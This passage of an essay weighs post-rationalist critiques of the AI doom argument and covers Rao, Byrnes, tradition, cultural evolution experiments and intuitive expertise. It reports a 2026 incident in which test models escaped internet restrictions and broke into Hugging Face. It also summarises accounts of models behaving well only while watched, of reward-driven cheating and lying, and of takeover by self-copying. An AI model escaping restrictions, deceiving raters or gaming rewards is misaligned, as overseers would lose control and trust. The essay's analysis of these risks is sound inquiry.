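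A robot body is only one route, however. Rao is willing to believe there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, which had no body and learned by playing millions of games against itself. This concession is odd, because he had used AlphaGo Zero as an example of what people should not reason from.

The first condition is the weak point. Rao holds that "intelligence" refers to nothing unless it belongs to an entity with experience, and he compares a superintelligent GPT to Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue. But GPT-3 could at least answer questions, whereas a colour cannot do anything. Rao has also just argued that experience does not depend on the level of intelligence. That doesn't show that intelligence can exist without experience, but he needs to explain why it can't, and he mostly asserts that it can't.

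Rao ends by imagining someone who trains an AI on richly structured sensory data until it acquires a self and then superhuman traits. He thinks such an AI might pose an alignment problem worth special attention, but that building one is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

### Steven Byrnes's question

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes on LessWrong, recognized a pattern in which a critic says that current AI will never reach human-level generality, concludes that worrying is silly, and then describes another kind of AI that would reach it. Byrnes was willing to assume that a powerful AI needs a robot body. In that case, he wrote, people can train AI in robot bodies, and sooner or later they will. Needing a body would not necessarily limit the number of copies, because the AI could copy itself into a simulated body and would then need only computing power.

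Another reader posted Byrnes's question below Rao's essay. If embodied AI could do the kinds of things people do, such as making plans and inventing technology, did Rao think

- (A) nobody will ever build it,
- (B) it will not want to crush humanity, or
- (C) it will not be able to?

Byrnes rejected all three. He argued that "never" is a very long time, that nobody has solved alignment, and that engineers will eventually be able to run the equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann's brain a hundred times faster, in billions of copies with different skills.

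Rao replied that his own pathway was full of massively unlikely steps, but conceded the point about "forever". He mainly argued that any AI with full worldlike experience would also have properties that brought it within the scope of normal engineering. Aligning it would be like "aligning" with sharks or with the virus that causes COVID-19. Extra computing power would not change this, because the hard part is dealing with the world, and a hundred times the computation does not make an agent a hundred times more effective. He suspects that effectiveness levels off, that people are already close to the limit, and that this may be part of why evolution never produced anything smarter.

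Another commenter replied that this was option (C), which seems right. It is also a much better argument than the one in the essay. If being smarter soon stops helping, superintelligence is a poor route to power whether or not the AI has experiences.

The evidence from evolution is weak, because large brains need a lot of food and make childbirth dangerous, and a data centre has neither problem. Byrnes's argument also doesn't require effectiveness to rise in proportion to computation. A modest advantage in speed, multiplied by a very large number of copies, might be enough. The commenter argued that an ordinary person cannot take over the US government mainly because he would have to recruit other people without getting arrested, whereas an AI could copy itself. But we don't know how much of people's failure comes from too little thinking and how much from slow experiments, missing materials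 and other people's resistance. Whatever the answer, Rao's comparison with a virus is not very reassuring, because COVID-19 killed millions of people without having a mind.

### Whether AI is an ordinary engineering risk

The same commenter tried to describe a disaster that even Rao would find strange. As a lower bound, he imagined an AI that did only what hackers already do, but faster, and suggested it could encrypt the hard disks of most of the world's computers. Rao said this was well within the history of engineering risk, like a reactor meltdown or a chemical leak. The commenter replied that people survive a meltdown and do things differently next time, whereas nobody could just write an incident report after a near-total shutdown of computing. Rao thought further debate was largely futile and proposed to let history judge. The commenter said he would like to, but he expected the other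 schools of AI to kill everyone first.

The most patient reply to Rao is *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, a LessWrong post that goes through his examples of normal risk and finds they have little in common. Bridges mostly fail one at a time. Thermostats are simple, and manufacturers can recall them. Nuclear weapons do not choose their own targets. None of these cases involves software that tries to deceive its users. Trading algorithms come closest, because even senior managers often cannot see how the algorithms reach decisions, and because a failure in one firm spreads to others in ways nobody planned, as happened in 2008.

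The post then makes much the same point as MIRI does about the first critical attempt. Normal engineering relies on updates and recalls, but the first badly misaligned AI might be in such wide use that nobody could recover from the damage. The post makes a partial exception for nuclear weapons, and here Rao's case is stronger than the post suggests. Engineers and governments have managed nuclear risk for decades without a practice nuclear war to learn from. But their safety record is far from exemplary, and the bombs were not working against the people guarding them, as a misaligned AI might.

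Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, now defends Rao's claim. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Buie-Moltz 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident and that talk of the models' autonomy conveniently excuses OpenAI.

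She may be right that normal precautions would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident was a normal risk in Rao's sense, and a leading AI company neglected those precautions. A proponent of the doom argument could accept both claims, because MIRI worries about a later system that finds a vulnerability its developers did not know they had to fix.

### What is left without consciousness

Several LessWrong readers did not see why Rao's argument involved subjective experience. One stopped reading partway through because the essay seemed to be about consciousness, which has very little to do with AI risk as people usually discuss it there. *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* makes the point with an example. Suppose a language model learns from some text that a worker has died. Could it use its owner's credit card to order flowers for the family from a florist's website? Would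 it know that flowers are appropriate, or might it commission a mausoleum? Either result matters to the card's owner, and neither seems to depend on whether there is something it is like to be the model.

The post offers two accounts of how AI could become dangerous. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a company that trains one model on many difficult tasks and uses human ratings as the reward. This training favours a model that plans over long periods and understands what its raters will approve of. Such a model could learn to behave well while people are watching. Richard Ngo, another researcher, describes a similar process in three phases. The model first forms internal representations of outcomes that tend to earn reward. It then learns enough about its situation to collect the reward while pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Finally, it becomes too capable for people to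 supervise and pursues those aims on a larger scale. According to the post, the last two phases were speculative when Ngo wrote.

A more recent version comes from Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Paul Christiano helped invent training AI on human feedback. According to Wiblin's summary of his lectures, training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and penalizing cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Rao objects to words like "want", but the claim is easy to restate without it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score, including cheating that nobody caught. People can test that claim without settling any questions about the models' inner life.

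So the doom argument loses very little if consciousness is left out. Rao's first condition then no longer applies, and most of what he says about bodies is relevant only as a guess about which kinds of training will work. Two of his objections remain, and they are stronger without the others. One is that success in several measurable tasks does not imply success at everything, so a proponent needs evidence about the particular abilities that a takeover would require. The other is his suspicion that thinking soon reaches its limits in the open world. A LessWrong reader asked critics like Rao to be equally precise about where the limit falls. Could one program play superhuman chess and drive a million miles without an accident? Could it also prove the Riemann hypothesis and found a billion-dollar company? Rao doesn't give a cut-off, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

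The argument also doesn't depend on AI resembling people. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, a short rationalist post, argues that AI poses a problem whether or not it does. If human-level AI works internally as people do, developers can copy it and speed it up, so progress could be very fast. If it works differently, people cannot use their familiarity with human minds to tell what it is trying to do. This reasoning is incomplete, because fast progress is not in itself a disaster and engineers control plenty of machines that are nothing like people. But it does show that Rao is criticizing a premise the argument doesn't require.

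Some people defend anthropomorphism as a forecasting tool. In Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the idea that AI might be sentient a category error. But he largely agrees with a commentator known as Roon that picturing "guys living in computers" will prepare people for the future better than avoiding that picture. Cowen compares this to the view, associated with the economist Milton Friedman, that a model with false assumptions can still be useful for prediction.

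### Time in place of intelligence

Rao had already proposed a replacement for "superintelligence" in his May 2021 essay *Superhistory, Not Superintelligence*. In a Twitter thread, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, he presents it as his attempt at "chemistry, not alchemy". He suggests thinking of AI as "Artificial Time". Training a model takes enormous computers, which process more experience than a person could have in many lifetimes. Using the finished model takes little computing power, so a person can in effect borrow that experience.

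The chess champion Magnus Carlsen grew up practising against computers, and Rao suggests that Carlsen might be 200 years old in chess terms, though Rao admits he made up the figure. Rao, who was 46, thought a good AI writing assistant might let him write like someone aged 1,046. He concludes that people are acquiring more time, not watching a superintelligence arrive.

This view does less to calm the fear than Rao supposes, though it is an attractive way to think about a chess coach or a search engine. Byrnes could use four claims from the same essay as premises. Rao writes that AI systems log decades of experience in a week, that self-driving cars pool what they learn in a way people cannot, that AI increasingly makes decisions in domains where people have no experience, and that slowing AI to the speed of human institutions would defeat the purpose of having it.

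The years are also a single countable quantity standing in for something vaguer, a move Rao condemned in 2022 with his bus schedule example. He partly admits this in the later essay, where he grants that his time-based model may also be philosophical nonsense, though of a different kind. In 2021 he also thought it interesting to ask how AI models understand the worlds in their data, but a year later he described the internet as a junk-heap that could not be about anything.

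### Rao's view in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses* (2026) separated three claims that he thought other commentators were conflating. He argued that nobody had shown that the AI agents invented an ultimate goal of their own, but that planning autonomy "clearly occurred" and the agents also seemed to have organized themselves to a significant degree. He published the piece under his own name, but in a newsletter section he labels AI-assisted, so the exact wording may not be his.

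This is hard to reconcile with *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. Rao still refuses to infer feelings from the agents' excited messages, but he no longer treats the absence of feelings as a reason to doubt that they planned. He could reply that developers now train these models by trial and error on tasks as well as on text, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. But then Byrnes was right that people would use a different kind of training if it was necessary, and they did not need to build a robot to do it.

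Rao also says that "anthropomorphism" is an insufficient criticism. He now criticizes what he calls the Mitty effect, after James Thurber's daydreaming character: a real cue sets off a familiar story, and people then mistake details of the story for evidence. The agents did this when they wrongly convinced themselves that the test's scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. Rao thinks rationalists did it too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took cooperation between agents as support for a particular theory of rational choice, though teamwork habits learned in training could also explain it. According to Rao, Mowshowitz also partly excused the agents' mistake about the scorer by arguing that a well-designed test would have worked as they expected. If both correct guesses and reasonable wrong ones support a theory, no single incident can count against it.

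That is a fairer criticism than calling people ghost hunters. As a remedy, Rao wants experiments in which the competing explanations predict different results, such as changing what an agent writes to itself and seeing whether it then acts differently. He is also harder on the sceptics than he used to be. He agrees with Khlaaf that the break-in used ordinary security holes, but says this does not make the agents' organization ordinary, any more than the chemistry of an ant trail makes the trail a chemical spill. He accepts that many of the rationalists' comparisons were legitimate and that the evidence deserves "serious updating".

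On September 13, 2026, Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Four days later he published *EA Safety*, subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." Judging by the subtitles, he seems to have come to support slower AI development for his own reasons, and still to have a low opinion of effective altruists.

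## The case for tradition over persuasive argument

Chapman and Rao look for faults in the AI doom argument. Other writers think this is often a bad way to decide whether to believe something, because a clever argument can be wrong in ways its audience cannot spot. They would rather trust custom. A practice that has survived generations of trial and error may contain knowledge that nobody can put into words, so they think people should not drop it just because they lost a debate about it.

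### Forests and cassava

James C. Scott's best-known example, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), is scientific forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber, and therefore how much revenue, a forest would yield. Foresters drew up tables for a standard tree and remade the forests to fit them, clearing the mixed woodland and its undergrowth and planting Norway spruce in straight rows. The first generation grew very well, but the second did badly, and Scott cites production losses of 20 to 30 percent. The first spruces had lived off soil enriched by the old forest, and the foresters had removed much of what would have renewed it. Because trees grow slowly, the damage took about a century to show clearly.

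Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the knowledge that such planners ignore, which is practical, local, learned by experience and hard to write down. One of his examples is the advice Squanto supposedly gave to settlers in New England, to plant corn when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Unlike a date in an almanac, this rule adjusts to a late spring.

The forest was not a custom, though, and its soil stayed fertile whether or not villagers knew why. The foresters Scott describes ruined a working forest because their theory was too simple, and later scientists explained the failure with a better theory.

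The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example closer to the claim in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava is a root that releases cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then separate the liquid from the solids. They boil the liquid to drink, but leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents sudden illness, so a sensible cook might conclude that the other steps are unnecessary. If she dropped them, she would poison her family over many years and would probably not work out why. Henrich adds that the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa without the Amazonian technique, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in Africa centuries later.

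Under an old conservative rule associated with G. K. Chesterton, people should not remove a fence until they know why somebody put it up. The rule is harder for Henrich's cook to apply, because perhaps nobody has ever known what the extra steps were for.

Scott Alexander reviewed *Seeing Like a State* in 2017. In his review of Henrich's book, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he retells its stories of European explorers who were stranded in unfamiliar places and usually starved to death even though food was plentiful. They were presumably as intelligent as the locals, but they had not inherited the right techniques.

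Customs can improve without anyone understanding them if the groups with better customs grow. *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2019), Alexander's collection of extracts from Henrich, gives the example of groups in the New Guinea Highlands that raise many pigs, which they can use to form alliances, repay debts and obtain wives. These groups attract newcomers and have more children, and their larger numbers help them in war. This process favours whatever helps a group outcompete its neighbours. Often that means useful knowledge, but a custom could also spread this way while making most of the group's members miserable.

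### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and three colleagues published a laboratory test of the idea that people can improve a technology without understanding how it works. French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student made five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the settings and speeds of the last two attempts.

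The average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, with a possible maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first generation averaged 4.6 correct predictions, and the fifth about 4.5. "They had no clue about why it works," Derex told Scientific American, in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*.

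In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. A wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and where the centre of mass was. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors experimented mostly with that factor. They understood it better than students without a theory did, but understood the other factor worse. So even a correct theory did some harm when it was incomplete, because it led people to neglect the factor it left out.

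The finding about understanding is less secure than the finding about speed. In the prediction test, students could answer "no difference", which was always wrong. A team in Lyon explained in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that students who expected all three answers to be equally common could have lost about a third of the marks. The team repeated part of the experiment with longer tests that left out this option, and found that understanding did rise as the wheels improved. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) reported a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg. They found the same general trends, but concluded that the task measures what people do and reveals little about how they think.

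Olivier Morin, a researcher who took no part in the study, told Scientific American that learners "do not tinker at random" and that the students had avoided settings that made the wheel worse in both respects. The experiment compared copying only with whatever theory a student could fit into 340 characters, so it does not show that custom beats good theory.

Still, all three versions support the modest claim that a chain of people can make something work much better without anyone in it having a full explanation. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, states the requirement as "selective copying of successful solutions". To copy selectively, people need to find out which solutions worked. The students had a timer and each run took about half a minute, whereas someone who changes a cassava recipe may wait years for a result.

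### Epistemic learned helplessness

Henrich explains how a custom can be right even when nobody can defend it, and Alexander offers a reason to keep the custom when somebody argues well against it. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) describes a friend in business who complained that he could not find people to hire who had the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend said that finding or creating such people was much of the purpose of the Center for Applied Rationality. Alexander nodded, but a few hours later he decided that creating them would be "the worst idea ever". He republished the essay in 2019 as the first part of a sequence that continued with his review of Henrich.

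When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and each seemed obviously correct to him. He stopped going back and forth after he read other crackpots. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, cannot be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the archaeology professors. He now won't change his mind about the Early Bronze Age even if someone brings him a brilliant new theory that makes complete sense to him.

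Alexander says that this is the correct Bayesian response, and the calculation is short:

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × P(it convinces me | true) / P(it convinces me | false).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that true theories about the Bronze Age convince him 90% of the time. If false ones convince him just as often, the fraction is 1, and feeling convinced should not affect his opinion. If false ones convince him only 30% of the time, the fraction is 3, and odds of 1 to 100 become 3 to 100. The calculation covers only the feeling of being convinced. If the argument led him to a fact he could check, such as the age of a piece of charcoal, that fact would be separate evidence.

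Someone who follows this rule keeps whatever beliefs she started with, so the rule only protects people who started with good ones. Alexander acknowledges this when he notes in parentheses that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

In Slate Star Codex's repost, Alexander writes that he trusts his own reasoning in most cases, apart from "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He thinks that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99% of people 99% of the time. To show the danger, he gives the example of a clever engineer who has never been fooled by a bad argument, and so becomes a terrorist when he hears a good argument for terrorism. But Alexander is glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments in this way, because only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

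### Bad ideas and the habits that contain them

Phil Goetz had made a related point four years earlier in a LessWrong post, *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009). He asks why adult converts to a religion are often more zealous than people who grew up with it. His answer is that people who grew up with the Bible have learned which commandments everyone ignores, but new converts haven't, so some of them try to do what the book says. Goetz compares dangerous ideas to germs and the unspoken exemptions to antibodies. These exemptions are often illogical, so a person who learns to reason consistently may drop them and keep the dangerous idea.

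*Buckets and memetic immune disorders* restates this in logical terms. Reasoning can convince you that P implies Q, and if you already believe P you then have to believe Q. But P may be a bad idea that did no harm while you kept it apart from everything else. (You could also give up P, but only if you thought of questioning it.)

One of Goetz's examples weakens the case for tradition. He says that Americans long believed all people are equal, but had blind spots so large that they did not free their slaves or let women vote. If so, the blind spots that served as antibodies protected slavery, and the people who lost them included the abolitionists. Goetz does not recommend conformity, which he thinks most people already overdo. He suggests treating a repulsive conclusion as a warning, and that just knowing reasoning can go wrong in this way may help most.

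A LessWrong reader soon connected the essay with AI. The reader wrote that most people pay lip service to saving the world and valuing every life equally, but the founders of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had acted on these ideas and seemed weird as a result. Another reader replied that people had no objection to saving the world, but found the institute weird because its method resembled science fiction.

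Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, used Alexander's essay directly against the doom argument. He is not a post-rationalist, and writes about rationalists as an outsider who finds them alarming. In his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), he remembers driving home through the forests of Vermont while a radio host interviewed conspiracy theorists, and arriving convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Nick Bostrom's scenarios about AI gave him the same feeling. Alexander's essay helped him make sense of that feeling because he, like Alexander, was very easy to persuade.

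Cegłowski distinguishes an inside view of an argument, which deals with its contents, from an outside view, which deals with who is making it and what it resembles. Suppose that people in funny robes come to your door and convince you that a UFO will arrive in two years. On the inside view you should join them, but on the outside view they belong to a cult, and their excellent argument for ignoring that fact is still part of the inside view. Cegłowski criticizes the argument that AI could destroy humanity from both views. From the inside, he doubts that intelligence brings control, and points out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier. From the outside, he thinks the belief works like a religion, with an AI in place of God, and that it makes people grandiose.

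The outside view depends on choosing the right comparison, and Cegłowski's own talk contains a different one. He begins in 1945, when somebody asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists did the calculation instead of dismissing the idea as apocalyptic, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could be confident because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, and he thinks we don't understand minds that well. But if the physicists had been unable to do the calculation, the strangeness of the idea would not have justified going ahead with the test.

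Parts of the talk are also out of date. Cegłowski called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", but researchers can now test claims like Christiano's about what training does to a model. The people making the argument have changed as well. Alexander's rule for ancient history was to believe the professors over the crackpots. Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings MIRI cites, is a professor, and other eminent researchers disagree with him, so the rule no longer gives a clear answer.

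### What post-rationalists can take from this

Chapman and Rao base their main criticisms of the doom argument on other grounds. Chapman replies to the chimpanzee comparison that human power came from accumulated culture, which is close to Henrich's thesis. Cegłowski makes the same point with the sitcom *Gilligan's Island*, in which the castaways cannot build a boat even though one of them is a brilliant professor. This point does not depend on distrusting arguments, and people can examine it on its merits.

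Sarah Perry's essay on ritual is closer to the case for custom. That case leads to a conclusion about AI only if being convinced is weak evidence in some fields, as Alexander claims, and AI is one of those fields. Cegłowski accepts both claims.

Someone who accepts these steps may decline to believe MIRI's argument even though she can't refute it, but that doesn't entitle her to conclude that it is false. If the argument is no evidence for her, it shouldn't change her view, and she still needs a reason for having been unworried in the first place. She should also distrust clever arguments that AI will be safe.

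### Customs that were wrong

Writers who defend tradition usually choose examples in which it turned out to be right. In a comment on Alexander's repost, a law student called theodidactus gave a good one from his research on eugenics. He found that nearly everyone involved in compulsory sterilization had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic, who reached a better conclusion than the other eight justices but gave no reasons for it. The student also thought that Butler was wrong about everything else, and wondered whether he had just been lucky. If that is even roughly true, Butler's way of deciding cases looks good only if this case is singled out.

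Other customs did harm for a long time. A reader of the 2013 essay, celandine13, looked through an 1880 handbook of herbal medicine and found that most of the treatments were "not just useless but poisonous". Trial and error should have eliminated them, but many sick people recover whatever they take, and then credit the poison. Trial and error can also be very slow. According to Henrich, Africans had been eating cassava for centuries without discovering the Amazonian method. The method may even get too much credit, if Amazonian peoples also evolved some resistance to cyanide.

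Scott and Henrich show that customs can contain knowledge that nobody can state, but they do not show how often this happens, and it is hard to see how anyone could count the cases.

The larger difficulty is that no custom has ever formed in response to superintelligence. Henrich's process needs many groups to try different things, and some to fail while others survive to be copied. If MIRI is right about the first critical attempt, nobody would be left to learn from a failure. If failures instead start small, people may develop good habits in time, but they do not have them yet. Older customs about weapons and powerful strangers might apply, but whether they count against building AI is a separate question.

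Alexander takes AI risk seriously. In 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with two endings, in one of which AI kills almost everyone. This is consistent with his earlier position, because he never said that he distrusts all arguments, and he has followed this subject for many years. But he had also read several rounds of the debate about Velikovsky, and each round convinced him, so he needs some way to tell that his judgment is reliable on AI.

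### When to trust an argument

Several commenters on Alexander's 2013 post suggested ways to judge weird claims. Celandine13 gave the example of "strong AI", which had confused her, so she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who did AI research. She ended up fairly sure of her picture of the field, although she had not learned all the mathematics. She thought most well-educated people could do the same with other weird claims. Another commenter replied that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as confident and believed global warming was a hoax.

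Another reader compared arguments to software and said that nobody should trust an argument before testing it against reality. Alexander answered that testing was the problem, because in fields like ancient history or nutrition, people can choose which studies to believe and how to interpret them. He added that crackpots do the least damage on questions that are easy to test.

The formula suggests that an expert should ask herself how often false arguments on this subject have convinced her. She can answer only if she later found out which arguments were false. Experience in a field helps if it includes discovering her own mistakes, but decades of experience without such discoveries may only make her more confident. There is also an easier test, which Alexander accidentally ran on himself. She can read MIRI, then Rao, then Byrnes's reply to Rao. If each seems unanswerable until she reads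 the next, she should not give much weight to how convincing she finds the last one.

Intuition is more trustworthy for some parts of the doom argument than for others. An engineer who trains AI models has made many predictions about what training would do and has seen some of them fail, so her sense that a claim about training is right is some evidence for it. No one has had a prediction about the goals of a superintelligence proved wrong, so she can't know whether she is any harder to fool on that subject than Cegłowski was on his drive home.

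## The case for intuition and embodied judgment

Intuition draws on what one person has seen and done, unlike custom, which stores what a group has learned over generations. Tyler Alterman praises intuition without explaining how it works. The best explanation is that people take in more through perception and practice than they can put into words. If so, someone who keeps feeling that an argument is wrong may have evidence against it before they can identify the false premise.

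### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot fully put into words. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist, wrote about the "felt sense", a vague bodily awareness of a whole situation that becomes clearer as a person tries out words for it and notices which ones fit. Embodied judgment relies on perception, practice and bodily feeling, and the person making the judgment may be unable to justify it.

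*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that infants were developing life-threatening infections even before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. Researchers went through particular cases with them and found a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who insisted on a textbook reason might have overruled a nurse who was right.

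Something similar could happen with an argument. Suppose a mathematician reads a long proof and feels that something went wrong around page nine. Her unease is evidence if she feels it more often with bad proofs than with good ones, just as feeling convinced is evidence only if true arguments convince her more often than false ones. Suppose she feels uneasy about 80% of bad proofs and 10% of good ones. Her unease then multiplies the odds that the proof is bad by 8, and she should recheck page nine before relying on the result.

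The conclusion that AI could destroy humanity would make most people uneasy even if every step of the argument for it were sound. If someone would feel uneasy about 80% of bad arguments for such a conclusion and 70% of good ones, her unease multiplies the odds that the argument is bad by only about 1.1. For her unease to count for more, she needs some reason to think she is reacting to the reasoning and not just to the thought of everyone dying.

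Defenders of intuition can also point out that asking people for reasons sometimes worsens their judgment. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, people who were asked to analyse why they liked or disliked several jams gave ratings further from those of experts than people who just tasted the jams. Someone asked which premise of the AI risk argument she rejects may similarly pick the one that is easiest to attack, lose the debate and conclude that her doubts were baseless. But the participants were judging jams they had tasted, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. Other researchers tried and failed to replicate evidence for a bolder claim, that people make better complicated decisions when they leave them to unconscious thought.

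### When intuition is a skill

Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Klein had studied experts who relied on it successfully. They expected to disagree about a lot but found that they mostly agreed.

Klein's early research found that commanders of firefighting companies usually thought of one option, imagined carrying it out, and changed it or moved on to another only if they foresaw a problem. He and his colleagues had guessed that a commander under pressure would compare two options. Commanders could rely on one because they had seen and imagined so many fires. Chess masters are similar, and researchers have estimated that each can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board.

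As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless as predictions, but his sense of understanding each candidate remained as strong as before.

Kahneman and Klein explain the difference by treating intuition as recognition. A situation provides a cue, and the cue brings back something the person has learned. Two conditions have to hold before this becomes a skill:

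1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues.
2. The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them, through practice and good feedback.

We have more reason to trust a fire commander's intuition that a floor is about to collapse than a trader's intuition that a share price is about to rise. A burning building probably gives some early sign of collapse, but public information about a company probably doesn't show where its share price will go, because traders would already have acted on it.

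Feedback has to be accurate as well as frequent, as Larrick and Feiler also emphasize in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

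Simple formulas often do better than people when the conditions don't hold. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical models forecast outcomes such as academic success and violence. The models used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case. Collins, in *Expertise*, points out that most fields where formulas beat experts lacked one of the two conditions. Recruiters and admissions officers, for instance, don't usually find out how the people they chose performed.

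A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg complicates the comparison between intuition and formulas. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out an equation that weighted the test's 11 scales to imitate that clinician's judgments. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

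Goldberg derived the weights from the clinicians' own judgments, so the clinicians must have known something useful. But they applied it inconsistently, while the equation treated the same test results the same way every time. In this case, tacit knowledge became more reliable once somebody wrote it down. Researchers also made the nurses' knowledge teachable by using the cues they had found to create a training programme for new nurses.

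Kahneman and Klein hold that valid cues must be specifiable at least in principle, even if the person using them doesn't know what they are. This supports giving someone time to work out what bothers her about an argument, but not permanently excusing her from explaining it, particularly if she has looked for years and found nothing.

The most damaging finding for the case for intuition is that skilled and worthless intuitions can feel the same. Kahneman and Klein write that "there is no subjective marker" to tell them apart. Confidence often depends on whether a person's information fits together, even when the information is flimsy. They advise people to judge an intuition by the environment it came from and the person's history of learning about that environment, rather than by how strong or deep the feeling is.

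### No one has practised on superintelligence

Nobody knows whether superintelligence meets the first condition, which would require reliable early signs of whether a far more capable AI would turn on people. It clearly fails the second, since no one has had any practice. By this test, neither a sceptic's sense that the idea is silly nor a believer's sense of dread is a skilled intuition.

People who work with AI are better placed to judge other questions. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their activities but not others, which they think is usual. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an engineer's intuitions are more reliable about training than about superintelligence, though she might feel equally sure of both.

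Experience can still help here. Klein believes that recognizing an unfamiliar situation is a sign of expertise. A good fire commander might not know how a fire will behave in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, but he should notice that it is unlike the fires he has learned from. An AI researcher could similarly sense that a new system is unfamiliar. That would be a reason to slow down and look harder rather than to dismiss the danger.

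Explicit reasoning has much the same problem. Meehl's review shows that people should often prefer a statistical model to a clinician's hunch, but researchers can fit such a model to cases with known outcomes and check it on new ones. There are no past superintelligences to fit a model to, so the review doesn't show that a list of written premises is better than a hunch. Several of MIRI's premises also contain the words "very probably", which somebody had to supply by judgment.

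Kahneman and Klein discuss a long study in which highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at making long-term forecasts of political events. They think the task was impossible because large historical developments are too complex to forecast, and they do not blame the experts for relying on intuition too much or too little. If the long-term effects of superintelligence are like that, neither a careful argument nor a refined gut feeling will predict them. MIRI would reply that the outcome is easier to predict than the details, but that is what people disagree about.

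Putting a number on a feeling doesn't turn it into a calculation either. In experiments on what psychologists call anchoring, researchers first ask whether the average German car costs more or less than some figure, and then ask for an estimate of the average. When the first figure is $100,000, Kahneman and Klein would expect estimates about $35,000 higher than when it is $30,000. The people affected confidently deny that the first figure influenced them. Anyone who hears MIRI's figure of 90% before naming a probability of extinction should probably worry about this. (So should anyone who first hears one in five million, the estimate of the philosopher David Thorstad.)

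Writing the reasoning down lets other people check parts of it. Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, and about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave that answer. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Anyone can find the mistake with a line of arithmetic, even if the wrong answer still feels right.

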